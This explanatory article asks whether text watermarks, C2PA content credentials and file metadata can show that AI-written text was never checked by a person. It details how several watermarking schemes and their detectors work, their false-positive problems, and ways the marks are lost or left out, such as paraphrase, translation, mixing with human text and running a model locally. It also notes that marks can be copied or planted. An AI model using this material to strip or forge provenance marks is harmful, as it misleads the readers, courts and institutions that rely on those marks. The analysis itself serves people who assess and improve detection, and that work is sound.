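# Can watermarks, credentials or accidental traces show that AI text went unverified?

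## What would it take to show that an AI text was never checked?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request. People use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft court filings, journal articles, student essays, official reports and other documents. The drafts can read fluently even when they contain false statements, garbled summaries or references to works that do not exist, so the usual advice is that a person should check a draft before relying on it. Some people skip that step and publish or file unverified AI output, which is AI-generated text that someone uses without a responsible person having checked its claims and sources.

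A judge, editor or examiner who receives such a text sees only the finished words and sometimes the file that holds them. Two kinds of evidence might help. A designed signal is a mark that somebody puts into content, or attaches to it, so that others can detect its origin. One example is a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector with a secret key can test for. An incidental trace is a feature that reveals AI use by accident, such as a chatbot's offer of further help left at the end of a pasted report.

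Watermarks and credentials are most directly evidence of provenance, meaning where a text came from and which tools handled it. The main difficulty is inferring from provenance whether anybody checked the text.

### Four questions that run together

Someone who complains that a text "is AI" may have any of these in mind:

- Did an AI take part in producing the text?
- How much of the text did the AI write?
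- Did anyone edit the text?
- Did anyone check it?

Knowing that AI helped write a text doesn't establish how much of the wording it produced or whether anyone checked the result. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes several writers who all use AI. One drafts an essay alone and asks a model only to correct the grammar. Another accepts a machine's outline but writes every sentence. A third supplies the argument, receives a machine-written draft, then rebuilds each paragraph and corrects the reasoning. AI took part in every case, but its share of the final wording ranges from a few commas to an amount that is hard to quantify. Only the third writer does anything like checking, and correcting the reasoning doesn't establish whether the sources in the draft exist.

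Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, turns such distinctions into a scheme authors can use to label their texts on three separate scales. Form records how the wording changed after the first version, from F0 (no change) to F4 (restructuring of the whole). Generation runs from G0 (fully human writing) to G5 (a designed pipeline of several machine steps). Evaluation runs from E0 (no review) to E4 (validation in several stages or by independent people). Xexéo labels the proposal itself F4, G4, E3, meaning it was heavily restructured, generated through a long conversation with a model, and reviewed in full by a human. Xexéo notes that "a polished text is not necessarily a reviewed text", and an article labelled F4, G4, E0 could look the same on the page.

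The middle steps of the Evaluation scale are also hard to classify as checked or unchecked. E1 means that only software looked at the text, and E2 means that a person reviewed selected parts. If a lawyer looks up three of the ten citations in a filing, it would be wrong to call the filing "never checked", even though the other seven citations are unchecked. Any test for unchecked text will face such partial checks. The scheme also depends on authors filling in the labels honestly, and a person who skipped the review has little reason to write E0, so evidence from the text itself would be useful.

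### Editing without checking, and checking without editing

Suppose a model drafts this sentence for a council report: "The bridge closed in March 2019 after inspectors found cracks in two piers." One reader checks the date, the cracks and the number of piers against the inspection report, finds them correct, and leaves the sentence unchanged. Another reader checks nothing but dislikes the rhythm, and writes: "Inspectors discovered cracking in two of the piers, and the council shut the bridge in March 2019." If the bridge had actually closed in 2018, the first reader would have caught the error and the second would have repeated it. The rewrite also adds an unchecked claim, that the council closed the bridge.

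The same can happen with a forty-page report. Someone who checks it carefully may leave nearly all of the model's wording in place, along with any marks it carries, while someone careless may reword much of it without checking it. A test for machine wording may well flag the checked report and pass the unchecked one.

The European Commission's (2026) *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* draws much the same line between editing and review. It defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance of a text by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, grammatical correction, automated review and a cursory sign-off do not count. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, an AI system writes an article, a second AI system reviews and edits it, and a human then skims it for grammar. The Commission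 wrote this definition for one labelling rule, and courts and journals need not adopt it, but a weaker one probably would not serve them.

Signs of editing could still be indirect evidence of checking if people who rework a text more also check it more. The evidence for this is mixed. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from a single week. In conversations where users kept refining the work instead of taking the first answer, they were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning. But in the roughly one-eighth of conversations that produced a document, code or similar output, users were 9.7 percentage points more likely than in other conversations to refine the result and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. These are correlations, and asking a chatbot for changes is only a rough stand-in for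 editing. Anthropic also could not see checks that people made outside the chat, where a careful person would make most of them. The figures show that refining and fact-checking can move in opposite directions, but they are too limited to show how often this happens.

Whether a text was checked is also a separate question from whether it is true. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, a study of social-media posts about disasters, point out that a human can post a false rumour while an AI system accurately restates an official warning. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of misinformation rules around the world, notes that signed provenance records verify a file's source and integrity but not whether its content is true. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of AI-written reports about software security flaws, argues that only correctness is worth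 testing, since a human analyst short of time can write an equally hollow report.

That argument seems right for an engineer deciding whether to act on a report. But a court or journal often has to decide whether a particular person did their duty. A filing that nobody checked can still be free of errors, and such filings will become more common as models improve. A conscientious checker can also miss a mistake. An error is therefore evidence, sometimes strong, that a text went unchecked, but it does not prove it alone.

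### How a model picks its words

The kinds of trace an AI text can carry depend on how it is generated. A language model writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random, choosing more likely tokens more often, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

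Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that has reached "cold and". A model will hardly ever continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 45 per cent and "grey" 35 per cent, and all other words share the remaining 20 per cent. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.45 gives "overcast", one from 0.45 up to 0.80 gives "grey", and a higher one gives one of the rarer words. The next set of probabilities depends on the text so far, including the word just picked, so a different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

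The software's freedom in choosing the next word, called entropy, varies through a text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" there is only one good continuation, "Mathematica", so the random choice hardly matters. A text watermark works by changing how the software makes these random choices, so it can only use the places where there is some entropy.

Because text generation involves random draws, the same request can produce a different text each time, so an examiner has no master copy to compare with a suspect essay. The examiner can only look for tendencies. A designed signal adds a tendency on purpose, but other tendencies are unplanned. For example, Anthropic mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect.

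The main obstacle is timing, because any pattern the draws leave in the wording is there before a person reads the text. An author who then spends a week in the archive confirming each claim leaves the wording, and therefore the pattern, unchanged. Anthropic accordingly says its own watermark can show only that Claude was likely involved at some point.

### Finding a trace, and failing to find one

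Two numbers describe how well a test detects a trace. The detection rate is how often the test flags a text that has the trace, and the false positive rate is how often it flags a text that does not. If a test flags 80 of 100 watermarked texts and 2 of 100 texts without a watermark, its detection rate is 80 per cent and its false positive rate is 2 per cent. Judging a test takes both numbers, since a test that flags every text has a perfect detection rate.

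Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the test flags a text. A stricter threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed texts. Zhou and Zhan tried fourteen set-ups of detectors that judge from wording alone, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms rare, and the best caught 3.6 per cent of the AI-generated posts. Those were short social-media messages, which give a detector little to work with, so the figure should not be applied to long documents. It does show that a detector set to keep false alarms rare can miss most AI-generated texts.

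The percentage a commercial detector displays may be neither of these rates. Schnell lists what the number could mean when an instructor sees "98% AI-generated": a probability, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, a ranking against a reference collection, or a raw score on a convenient scale. None of these measures whether the student checked the essay.

A test may find nothing in an AI-written text because the trace was never there, because it was lost, or because the test missed it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page, lists ordinary ways this can happen with the company's own marks. The text may come from a model that did not yet support marking. It may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it, translated it or mixed it into other writing. With files, saving in another format or taking a screenshot can strip the attached record. If half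 of all AI texts carried a given trace, and the test found 80 per cent of those, 60 AI texts in every 100 would come back clean. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, a commentary on Claude's watermark, concludes that "absence rules almost nothing out".

If nearly all AI text carried a mark that was hard to remove, the absence of a mark would be stronger evidence that AI didn't write a text. It still would not show that a person had checked the text.

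### The comparison that matters

Forensic scientists have faced this problem with fibres, glass and DNA. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about what somebody did. Showing that material found on a person came from a particular place does not show that the person carried out a particular act there. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (2015), in a notice about the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, observes that experts often report on the source, while lawyers also want to know about the activity. A watermark is evidence about the source of a text, whereas the claim that nobody checked the text is about activity, and is unusually difficult because it concerns something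 that did not happen.

According to Schnell, an accuser has to go from showing that a text resembles machine writing to showing that a machine produced it, then show what a particular person did, and finally show that the person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and even a very good detector helps only with the earlier ones.

The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to weigh an observation by asking how much more probable it would be if one account were true rather than the other. Most studies of AI detection compare AI text with human text, but here an AI wrote the text on both accounts, which differ only in whether anyone checked it. The weight of a watermark, credential, leftover code or invented reference therefore depends on how much more often it appears in unchecked AI text than in checked AI text.

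A trace is evidence that an AI text was never checked only if it appears more often in unchecked AI texts than in checked ones, and the higher the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the evidence. A trace found in 90 per cent of both groups would have a ratio of one, so it would not help show that nobody had checked the text, although it would be excellent evidence of AI use. A trace found in 10 per cent of unchecked texts and 1 per cent of checked ones would have a ratio of ten. Finding it would be evidence that nobody had checked the text, although nine in ten unchecked texts would not contain it. Even a high ratio does not by itself make it more likely than not that a given text went unchecked, because that also depends on the other evidence and on how common unchecked text is.

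There seem to be two ways for a trace to have a ratio well above one. Checking may remove the trace directly, because anyone who opens the sources is bound to find the problem and fix it. Or the trace may survive because of the same haste that leads people to skip the check, as when an author pastes an answer without reading to the end. This second link is weaker because it depends on habits, and an author who has confirmed every figure can still paste the final version carelessly.

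## How does a watermark get into text, and what does finding it prove?

Each time a language model's software picks a token, it uses a random number, and a reader of the finished text cannot tell where that number came from. A company can therefore watermark text by replacing the ordinary random number generator with a calculation on a secret key and the last few tokens. The results look random to anyone without the key. Somebody with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the words in a passage agree with it more often than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. Nobody at the table would notice a difference, but an observer who knew the digits could work out afterwards that the moves probably came from pi.

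Several methods use this idea. They differ in how they turn the keyed numbers into a choice of word, which affects how much text a detector needs.

### Replacing chance with a key

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that while working at OpenAI in autumn 2022, he devised what he believes was the first such scheme. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it. OpenAI's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they worried that customers would leave for a competitor that did not mark its text. Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme, but researchers adopted it as Gumbel-max, named after a probability distribution that appears in one way of writing the rule.

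In a simplified version of the earlier example, the sentence has reached "cold and", and the next word can be "overcast" (45 per cent probability), "grey" (35 per cent) or "bleak" (20 per cent). For each candidate, the software runs the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate through a scrambling function, which returns a number u between 0 and 1. It then computes u^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability, and picks the candidate with the highest result. If the function returns 0.50 for "overcast", 0.80 for "grey" and 0.30 for "bleak", the results are about 0.21, 0.53 and 0.002, so the software writes "grey".

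The exponent favours likely words just enough that, across all possible keys, a word with a probability of 35 per cent is chosen 35 per cent of the time. The method therefore keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the source of the randomness.

The detector needs the key and the text. For each token it recomputes u and adds −ln(1 − u) to a running total. In text without the watermark, u is an arbitrary number and this score averages 1 per token. In watermarked text the chosen words tend to have high values of u, so the total grows faster. The "grey" above scores 1.61. The average score of a chosen word depends on the probability the model gave it. A word that was certain averages 1, the same as unmarked text, while a word with a probability of 1/2 averages 1.5 and one with a probability of 1/4 averages about 2.1. Watermarked text with a hundred even choices between two words would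 therefore average a total of 150, compared with 100 for unmarked text, which has a standard deviation of 10.

The detector does not need the prompt or the model's probabilities, because u depends only on the key and the nearby tokens. In a reply to a reader, Aaronson says that detecting the watermark without them was in some sense the main technical problem the scheme solved. If someone deletes the chatbot's opening paragraph and publishes the rest, the detector can still test what remains.

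With a fixed key, Gumbel-max gives the same answer every time a request is repeated, because the same request leads to the same numbers. Users expect some variety when they ask again, and much of the later work is about restoring it without losing the signal.

### Counting green words

The green-list method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, is easier to follow by hand. At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding token to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the weight of every green token before drawing one. If the software multiplied the green weights by seven, and "overcast" and half of the rarer words were green, the probability of "overcast" would rise from 45 to about 73 per cent. The split changes with the preceding token, so "overcast" may well be red elsewhere.

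Unlike Gumbel-max, the original green-list method changes the model's probabilities, and a heavy bias can make the writing worse. But a near-certain word is still likely to be chosen. If "Mathematica" had a probability of 99.9 per cent and fell on the red list, the same bias would leave it above 99 per cent.

To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts. Let T be the number of tokens it scores, G the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and the test statistic is

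z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the distance between the count and its expected value, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green each time, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. The expected count for unmarked text is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. If the color of each unmarked token were like the toss of a fair coin, a count of 130 or more would occur in about one in 75,000 unmarked passages of this length.

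A passage of 20 tokens with 13 green has the same share of green tokens, 65 per cent, but z is only 1.3, and about one in eight unmarked passages of that length would have 13 or more green tokens. Detectors do badly on short texts because the expected surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the length.

### Tournaments, budgets and several keys

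*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that chooses each token through a small tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. For example, eight candidates might be "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "bleak" once. The key and the preceding tokens assign each word a 0 or a 1 for each round. In each round, the software pairs off the remaining candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher value for that round, breaking ties at random, until one is left. If "grey" has the values 1, 0 and 1 over three rounds, it has a good chance of being chosen.

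A detector recomputes the values for the words that appear. These values average one half in unmarked text and more in words that won a tournament. On average, the tournament does not change a word's chance of selection, because both contestants in each pairing come from the model's own distribution and a random key is equally likely to favour either. When all eight draws are "Mathematica", the tournament cannot affect which word is chosen.

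DeepMind also tested whether users noticed the watermark. According to Anthropic, which uses a version of the method for Claude, DeepMind sent part of its Gemini traffic to a watermarked model and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

OpenAI's textGrain, introduced in October 2026, addresses the problem of repeated answers by limiting how much the key can influence the choice of words. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the mechanism. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table of random scores, with one row for each block and several columns. It then computes a matching between blocks and columns that makes high scores as common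 as possible, subject to two limits. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability that the model gave it, and the matching must stay within what OpenAI calls an entropy budget. The software selects a column, draws a block according to the matching, and picks a word from that block according to the model's relative probabilities. The detector looks up each word's score in the table and adds up the scores, much as in Gumbel-max.

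The budget is a fraction β of the entropy at that position. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, the entropy is one bit. If β is 0.4, the key can account for at most 0.4 bits, and ordinary randomness supplies the rest. If β is 0, there is no watermark.

This seems to have a drawback. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that when the number of columns is fixed, textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max in text where the next word is highly predictable. Let n be the length of an unedited text and Δ the typical chance that the model picks something other than its most likely word. As texts get longer, Gumbel-max remains detectable if Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but textGrain remains detectable only if Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. For 10,000 tokens, those thresholds are very roughly one in 10,000 and one in 100. The proof concerns texts that grow without limit,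 so these numbers are no guide to a particular document. The weakness comes from the limited number of columns rather than the budget itself, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another scheme that loses the same amount of entropy but remains detectable where textGrain is not.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite impression. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's claim that textGrain did at least as well as the rival methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, though OpenAI gave no figures. Both results can be right, because the theory is about very predictable text, where any method struggles, and textGrain could still do well on ordinary prose.

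*Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 research post from the French AI company Mistral, returns to Gumbel-max. Mistral's method, Keyrings, uses several secret keys where the original used one, so a repeated request can lead to a different answer. Its detector, TextOrca, groups tokens into bands by probability and weights the bands differently so that the many tokens that carry almost no signal don't drown out the rest. Mistral designed the detector to give a conservative estimate of how often an unmarked text would score as high as the text being tested, without sample texts to tune it. The company published machine-checked proofs with the method.

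### Passages that carry little signal

All of these methods depend on places where the model could have chosen different words. Short passages have few such places, and so do passages where accuracy or convention dictates the wording, as with dates, names, formulas and quotations. A court filing made up largely of case names, statutory language and quoted judgments would presumably carry less signal than a reflective essay of the same length, although the filing may be the text people most want to test.

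Rijo reports that OpenAI tested the detector on unedited passages about psychology, with the false positive rate set at 1 per cent. It found the watermark in about 80 per cent of passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and in about 95 per cent of passages of 400 tokens. OpenAI described detection as "substantially lower" for material with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics.

Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent at a target false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of OpenAI's. But the companies did not test their methods on the same texts, so the figures cannot show which method is better.

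Sources disagree about how well code can be watermarked. Anthropic says that code generally carries less watermarking than other writing because changing a symbol would often break the program, and that the mark survives mainly in places such as comments, where the wording is arbitrary. Aaronson argues that most code has plenty of entropy, since a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, write a + b or b + a, and solve each small problem in several ways. Code does allow these choices, but a detector can use only those where the model is reasonably likely to produce more than one option. If a model nearly always names its loop counter "i", that name provides almost no signal, even though many others would have worked.

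If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation on a page they wrote, nearly every word that comes back is theirs, and only the few changes can carry the watermark. But when Claude translates a page that a person wrote, it chooses every word of the translation, so the watermark runs through all of it.

Mixing machine text with human text also weakens the signal. If the 200-token passage from the earlier example appears in a 2,000-token report and a person writes the other 1,800 tokens, about 900 of those will be green by chance. The report will then have about 1,030 green tokens, compared with the 1,000 expected without a watermark. The statistic z falls from 4.2 to 1.3, which is little evidence of a watermark. An examiner who tests the report in ten separate pieces may find the marked one. But at a false positive rate of 1 per cent per test, an entirely unmarked report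 has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, unless the examiner uses a stricter threshold.

### Who marks text now

Companies began marking text widely in 2026, largely because European Union law now requires it. Whether a given text is marked depends on the provider and sometimes on where the user is.

Anthropic marks text worldwide, and said at launch in August 2026 that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The mark covers supported models in the Claude apps, in Claude Code, through the API (the interface that lets other software use the model), and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In August only new models had the watermark, but Anthropic's current list also includes several older ones, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these older models may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes the sampling settings.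 For example, lowering the temperature makes the model pick the most likely words more often, which removes the choices between words that a watermark needs.

Google DeepMind uses SynthID-Text in all its Gemini text models, according to Aaronson.

OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. Its announcement of 5 October 2026, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that eligible EU text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was to start carrying the watermark over the following weeks. The watermark is off by default in the API, but customers anywhere can turn it on for certain models. Outside the EU, ChatGPT does not mark text by default.

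Mistral started marking its AI output on 2 December 2026. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is on by default in its chat assistant, Vibe, but customers of its API and its developer platform, Studio, must opt in. KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026) adds that Mistral does not mark source code, transcriptions, text that its software reads from scanned images, or content that users upload.

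Two people could send the same request to ChatGPT, one in Lyon and one in Chicago, and only the person in Lyon might receive watermarked text. A business could build a writing tool on OpenAI's or Mistral's API and leave the watermark off. The software adds the watermark as it picks the words, so anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out that step. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't detect the watermark in text from Gemini, even though both companies use versions of the same method.

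### How often a detector flags unmarked text

A company that sets its detector for a false positive rate of 1 per cent intends it to flag one unmarked text in a hundred. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that holds. They drew 1,000 random keys for each of seven text detectors and ran the detectors on the first 1,000 tokens of up to 10,000 unmarked documents from each of several public collections. Two of the seven are stand-ins for detectors that companies use. OpenAI's detector is not public, so they rebuilt textGrain from its technical report. Google and Anthropic have not published the details of their detectors, so they assumed that these follow the main version in the 2024 SynthID-Text paper.

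They found two separate problems, the first of which concerns the key. The usual mathematical guarantee limits the false positive rate averaged over all the keys a company might have drawn, but a company draws one key and uses it on everything. Suppose that nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the other one flags 10 per cent of it. The average is 1 per cent, which meets a 1 per cent guarantee, but a company that drew the bad key would wrongly flag a tenth of human writing for as long as it used that key.

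Keys like this exist because human texts resemble one another. In English, the word "the" precedes many nouns. If a key in the green-list method happens to put the most common of those nouns on the green list that follows "the", nearly every English text contains extra green tokens. Unmarked tokens therefore don't behave quite like independent coin tosses, and the odds of one in 75,000 in the earlier example hold only on average over keys.

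Dao and colleagues call a key bad if its false positive rate is above 1.5 per cent when the target is 1 per cent. For the green-list method and Gumbel-max, around a tenth of keys were bad on ordinary web pages, even though the average rate over all keys was just below 1 per cent. For the rebuilt textGrain, the average stayed at about 1 per cent on every collection. None of its keys were bad on ordinary web pages and at most 4.5 per cent were bad on any collection, though the worst keys wrongly flagged more than 2 per cent of texts. textGrain seems to do better because it uses the four preceding tokens, while the green-list method uses one. A given run of four tokens is rare, so it cannot shift the scores of many texts, except in repetitive material such as the licence notices at the top of computer programs.

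The second problem is larger, and it affects the SynthID detector that Dao and colleagues believe is in use. That detector produces a learned score, and no formula gives the range of scores that unmarked text should produce. The operator instead has to score a sample of unmarked texts and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of them exceed it. This solves the problem of the key, since the operator sets the threshold using the key in use, but the 1 per cent rate holds only if later unmarked texts resemble the sample.

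Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on 10,000 web pages and then tested it on other kinds of writing. The table's SynthID columns give the results for a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. The textGrain columns, included for comparison, show the rebuilt detector without calibration, at the threshold its own formula sets for the same target. The false positive rates are means over 1,000 keys, so a particular key may do better or worse.

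| Unmarked text | SynthID: mean false positive rate | SynthID: bad keys | textGrain (rebuilt): mean false positive rate | textGrain (rebuilt): bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages like the sample | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Patents | 1.3% | 12.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 95.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Company emails | 10.7% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
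| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 100% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 100% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The average key flagged about a third of unmarked programs. Dao and colleagues report a rate above 40 per cent for the worst of the 1,000 keys. Calibration also became less reliable over time. When they calibrated on web text from one year and tested on text from a later year, the share of bad keys grew with the gap between the years, and it grew fastest for the SynthID detector.

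The 20.8 per cent false-positive rate for court opinions would worry a judge most. If 100 of 1,000 legal documents carry the watermark, a detector that finds all 100 would also flag 9 of the other 900 at the advertised rate of 1 per cent, so about 92 per cent of its hits would be right. At 20.8 per cent, it would flag about 187 of the others, and only about 35 per cent of its hits would be right.

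The experiment shows that an advertised false positive rate of 1 per cent means little until the operator says what kind of text it comes from. A court or university that receives a hit could reasonably ask for the rate on filings or essays, measured with the key in use. Google's or Anthropic's detector may make fewer mistakes than the one tested, because either company may have calibrated on a much wider range of writing than web pages or may use a different detector. Dao and colleagues also tried a plainer SynthID detector, which averages the tournament values and uses a standard formula for the threshold. Its mean false positive rate stayed just under 1 per cent on every collection, and at 1,000 tokens it still found 97.8 per cent of marked texts, so the fault is not in the watermark.

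Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for detectors with a mathematical guarantee. If the target is α, the detector should flag a text only when the calculated chance of such a score in unmarked text is at most α²/4. For a 1 per cent target, this is 0.0025 per cent, or one in 40,000.

At that setting, the false positive rate averaged over keys is at most 0.0025 per cent. No more than 0.5 per cent of keys can then have a false positive rate above 0.5 per cent, because any more would push the average over the limit. So the chance of drawing such a key is at most 0.5 per cent, and the chance that any other key flags a given unmarked text is also at most 0.5 per cent. Together, these chances add up to no more than the 1 per cent target. This holds for any kind of text people submit, including text on a new subject.

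In the green-list example, the stricter rule would raise the number of green tokens the detector needs from 117 to about 129 out of 200. The passage with 130 would still narrowly meet that threshold.

No watermark had a bad key under the new threshold, but the threshold also lowers detection rates. On passages of 1,000 tokens, the size of the drop varied widely. The rebuilt textGrain stayed at 99.9 per cent, while the green-list method fell from 99.8 to 99.3 per cent, Gumbel-max from 98.6 to 95.3, and the plain SynthID detector from 97.8 to 93.4. GaussMark, an experimental method that hides its signal in the numbers that make up the model, fell from 99.4 to 89.4 per cent. Part of the difference arises because different models wrote the test texts. Detection rates drop more on shorter passages because they contain less evidence.

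This remedy does not work for the calibrated SynthID detector, because its false positive rate is reliable only for text like the sample used to calibrate it. Measuring a false positive rate as low as one in 40,000 would also take at least 40,000 sample passages for each key. Dao and colleagues recommend against relying on calibrated detectors where a false accusation would be seriously harmful. That seems sensible, because the simpler detector for the same watermark has a detection rate only a few percentage points lower on long texts.

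### What a hit means

When a reliable detector finds a company's watermark in a long enough passage, one of that company's models probably chose many of the words. This is stronger evidence than an impression of style, because the examiner can calculate the odds of a coincidence. The conclusion is still narrow, since Anthropic's mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Someone who had learned the pattern could also, in principle, have planted it. Dao and colleagues note that watermarks are easier to copy when they depend on only a few preceding tokens.

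Finding a watermark also does not show who did the thinking. Anthropic says that its watermark "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" A historian might spend a year writing an article in Portuguese and then have Claude translate it. A student might get a whole essay from a one-line prompt. Both texts would carry the watermark throughout, because Claude chose the words in both. A third person might take an argument, its structure and its sources from Claude but write the prose themselves, and a detector would find no watermark.

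A strong score also doesn't measure how much the model contributed, because length and subject matter affect the score so much. A long personal essay that Claude rewrote can score higher than a short mathematical answer that Claude wrote entirely.

Checking a text's claims without editing it does not change its watermark score. According to OpenAI's figures, the detector has about a 95 per cent chance of flagging 400 tokens of unedited, watermarked text about psychology, whether or not anyone looked up the studies it mentions.

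## What do signed credentials and ordinary file metadata record?

A watermark is part of the wording, so it stays with the text when someone copies it. Content credentials and ordinary metadata belong to the file that holds the text. A credential is a signed statement of which tool made or changed the file, and companies attach it so that others can check the file's origin. Word processors and PDF software record ordinary metadata, such as the author's name and total editing time, for their own purposes, so it is an incidental trace.

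Signed credentials and ordinary file metadata record much of the same information, such as dates and the names of programs. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, but a credential has a signature that exposes tampering.

### How a credential works

Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Suppose a chatbot produces the council's report on the closed bridge as a PDF, and the company that runs the chatbot supports the standard for PDFs.

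The software first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets out the minimum for a newly generated file: an action called "created", the time, the name of the software and a source type. For content entirely from a trained model, the source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".

The software then ties these statements to this PDF by computing a hash, a short code that depends on every byte it covers. C2PA recommends SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the credential, because a credential cannot contain a hash of itself.

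Next, the software puts references to the assertions, including the one that holds the hash, into a claim, which it signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim. A certificate links the key to a named signer. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the coalition keeps a trust list of the authorities that issue these certificates to hardware and software makers.

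A program that validates the PDF checks the signature, confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list, and recomputes the hashes to see whether anything has changed.

Even a tiny change to a file changes its hash. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25, and the remaining characters are different too. If a council officer opens the report in a program that ignores credentials and changes 2019 to 2018, the old hash will no longer match the file. The validator can detect that the bytes differ, but not whether the officer corrected a date, introduced a wrong one or deleted a space.

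An editing program that supports the standard can add a second credential, which begins with the action "opened", refers back to the first and lists the changes. The source type "humanEdits" marks changes that a person made. In a PDF with structural tags, the credential can record that an AI wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. It can also store the prompt, although C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

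This record could show how much an AI wrote far better than a watermark score can, but only if every program in the chain keeps it. The standard also lets a program leave out the location of a change if the program cannot record that location precisely. Many platforms strip metadata from the files they handle. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository, where a reader can find it through a watermark or a fingerprint of the content.

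In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it was in the early stages of studying signed metadata for text, and argued that a signature means there are "no false positives". This is right in one sense, because an unmarked essay has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature by accident, while a watermark detector will flag some unmarked essays.

A valid credential, like a watermark, can mislead people about who wrote a file. A file may carry a Claude credential when Claude only converted it to another format. The company whose software processed the file signs the credential, and C2PA does not require validators to judge whether the signed statements are true.

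### Can a credential record human review?

A signed credential can record human oversight in a limited way. Version 2.4 of the standard has an assertion for AI disclosure, which must give the type of model and may include a field called "humanOversightLevel". Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026), part of the code the company publishes for handling credentials, lists three values for this field: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated".

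The value "human_validated" on a court filing does not by itself show who validated the text, or whether that person opened the sources or only skimmed for grammar. Under the European Commission's definition, opening the sources would count as human review and skimming for grammar would not. A publisher could add the reviewer's name and a list of what they checked to the assertion's metadata, but these details are optional, as is the whole field.

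A chatbot's software signs the file as it creates it, so the value "Prompt_guided", like a watermark, is in place before the user has read the text. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether anyone checked the text later.

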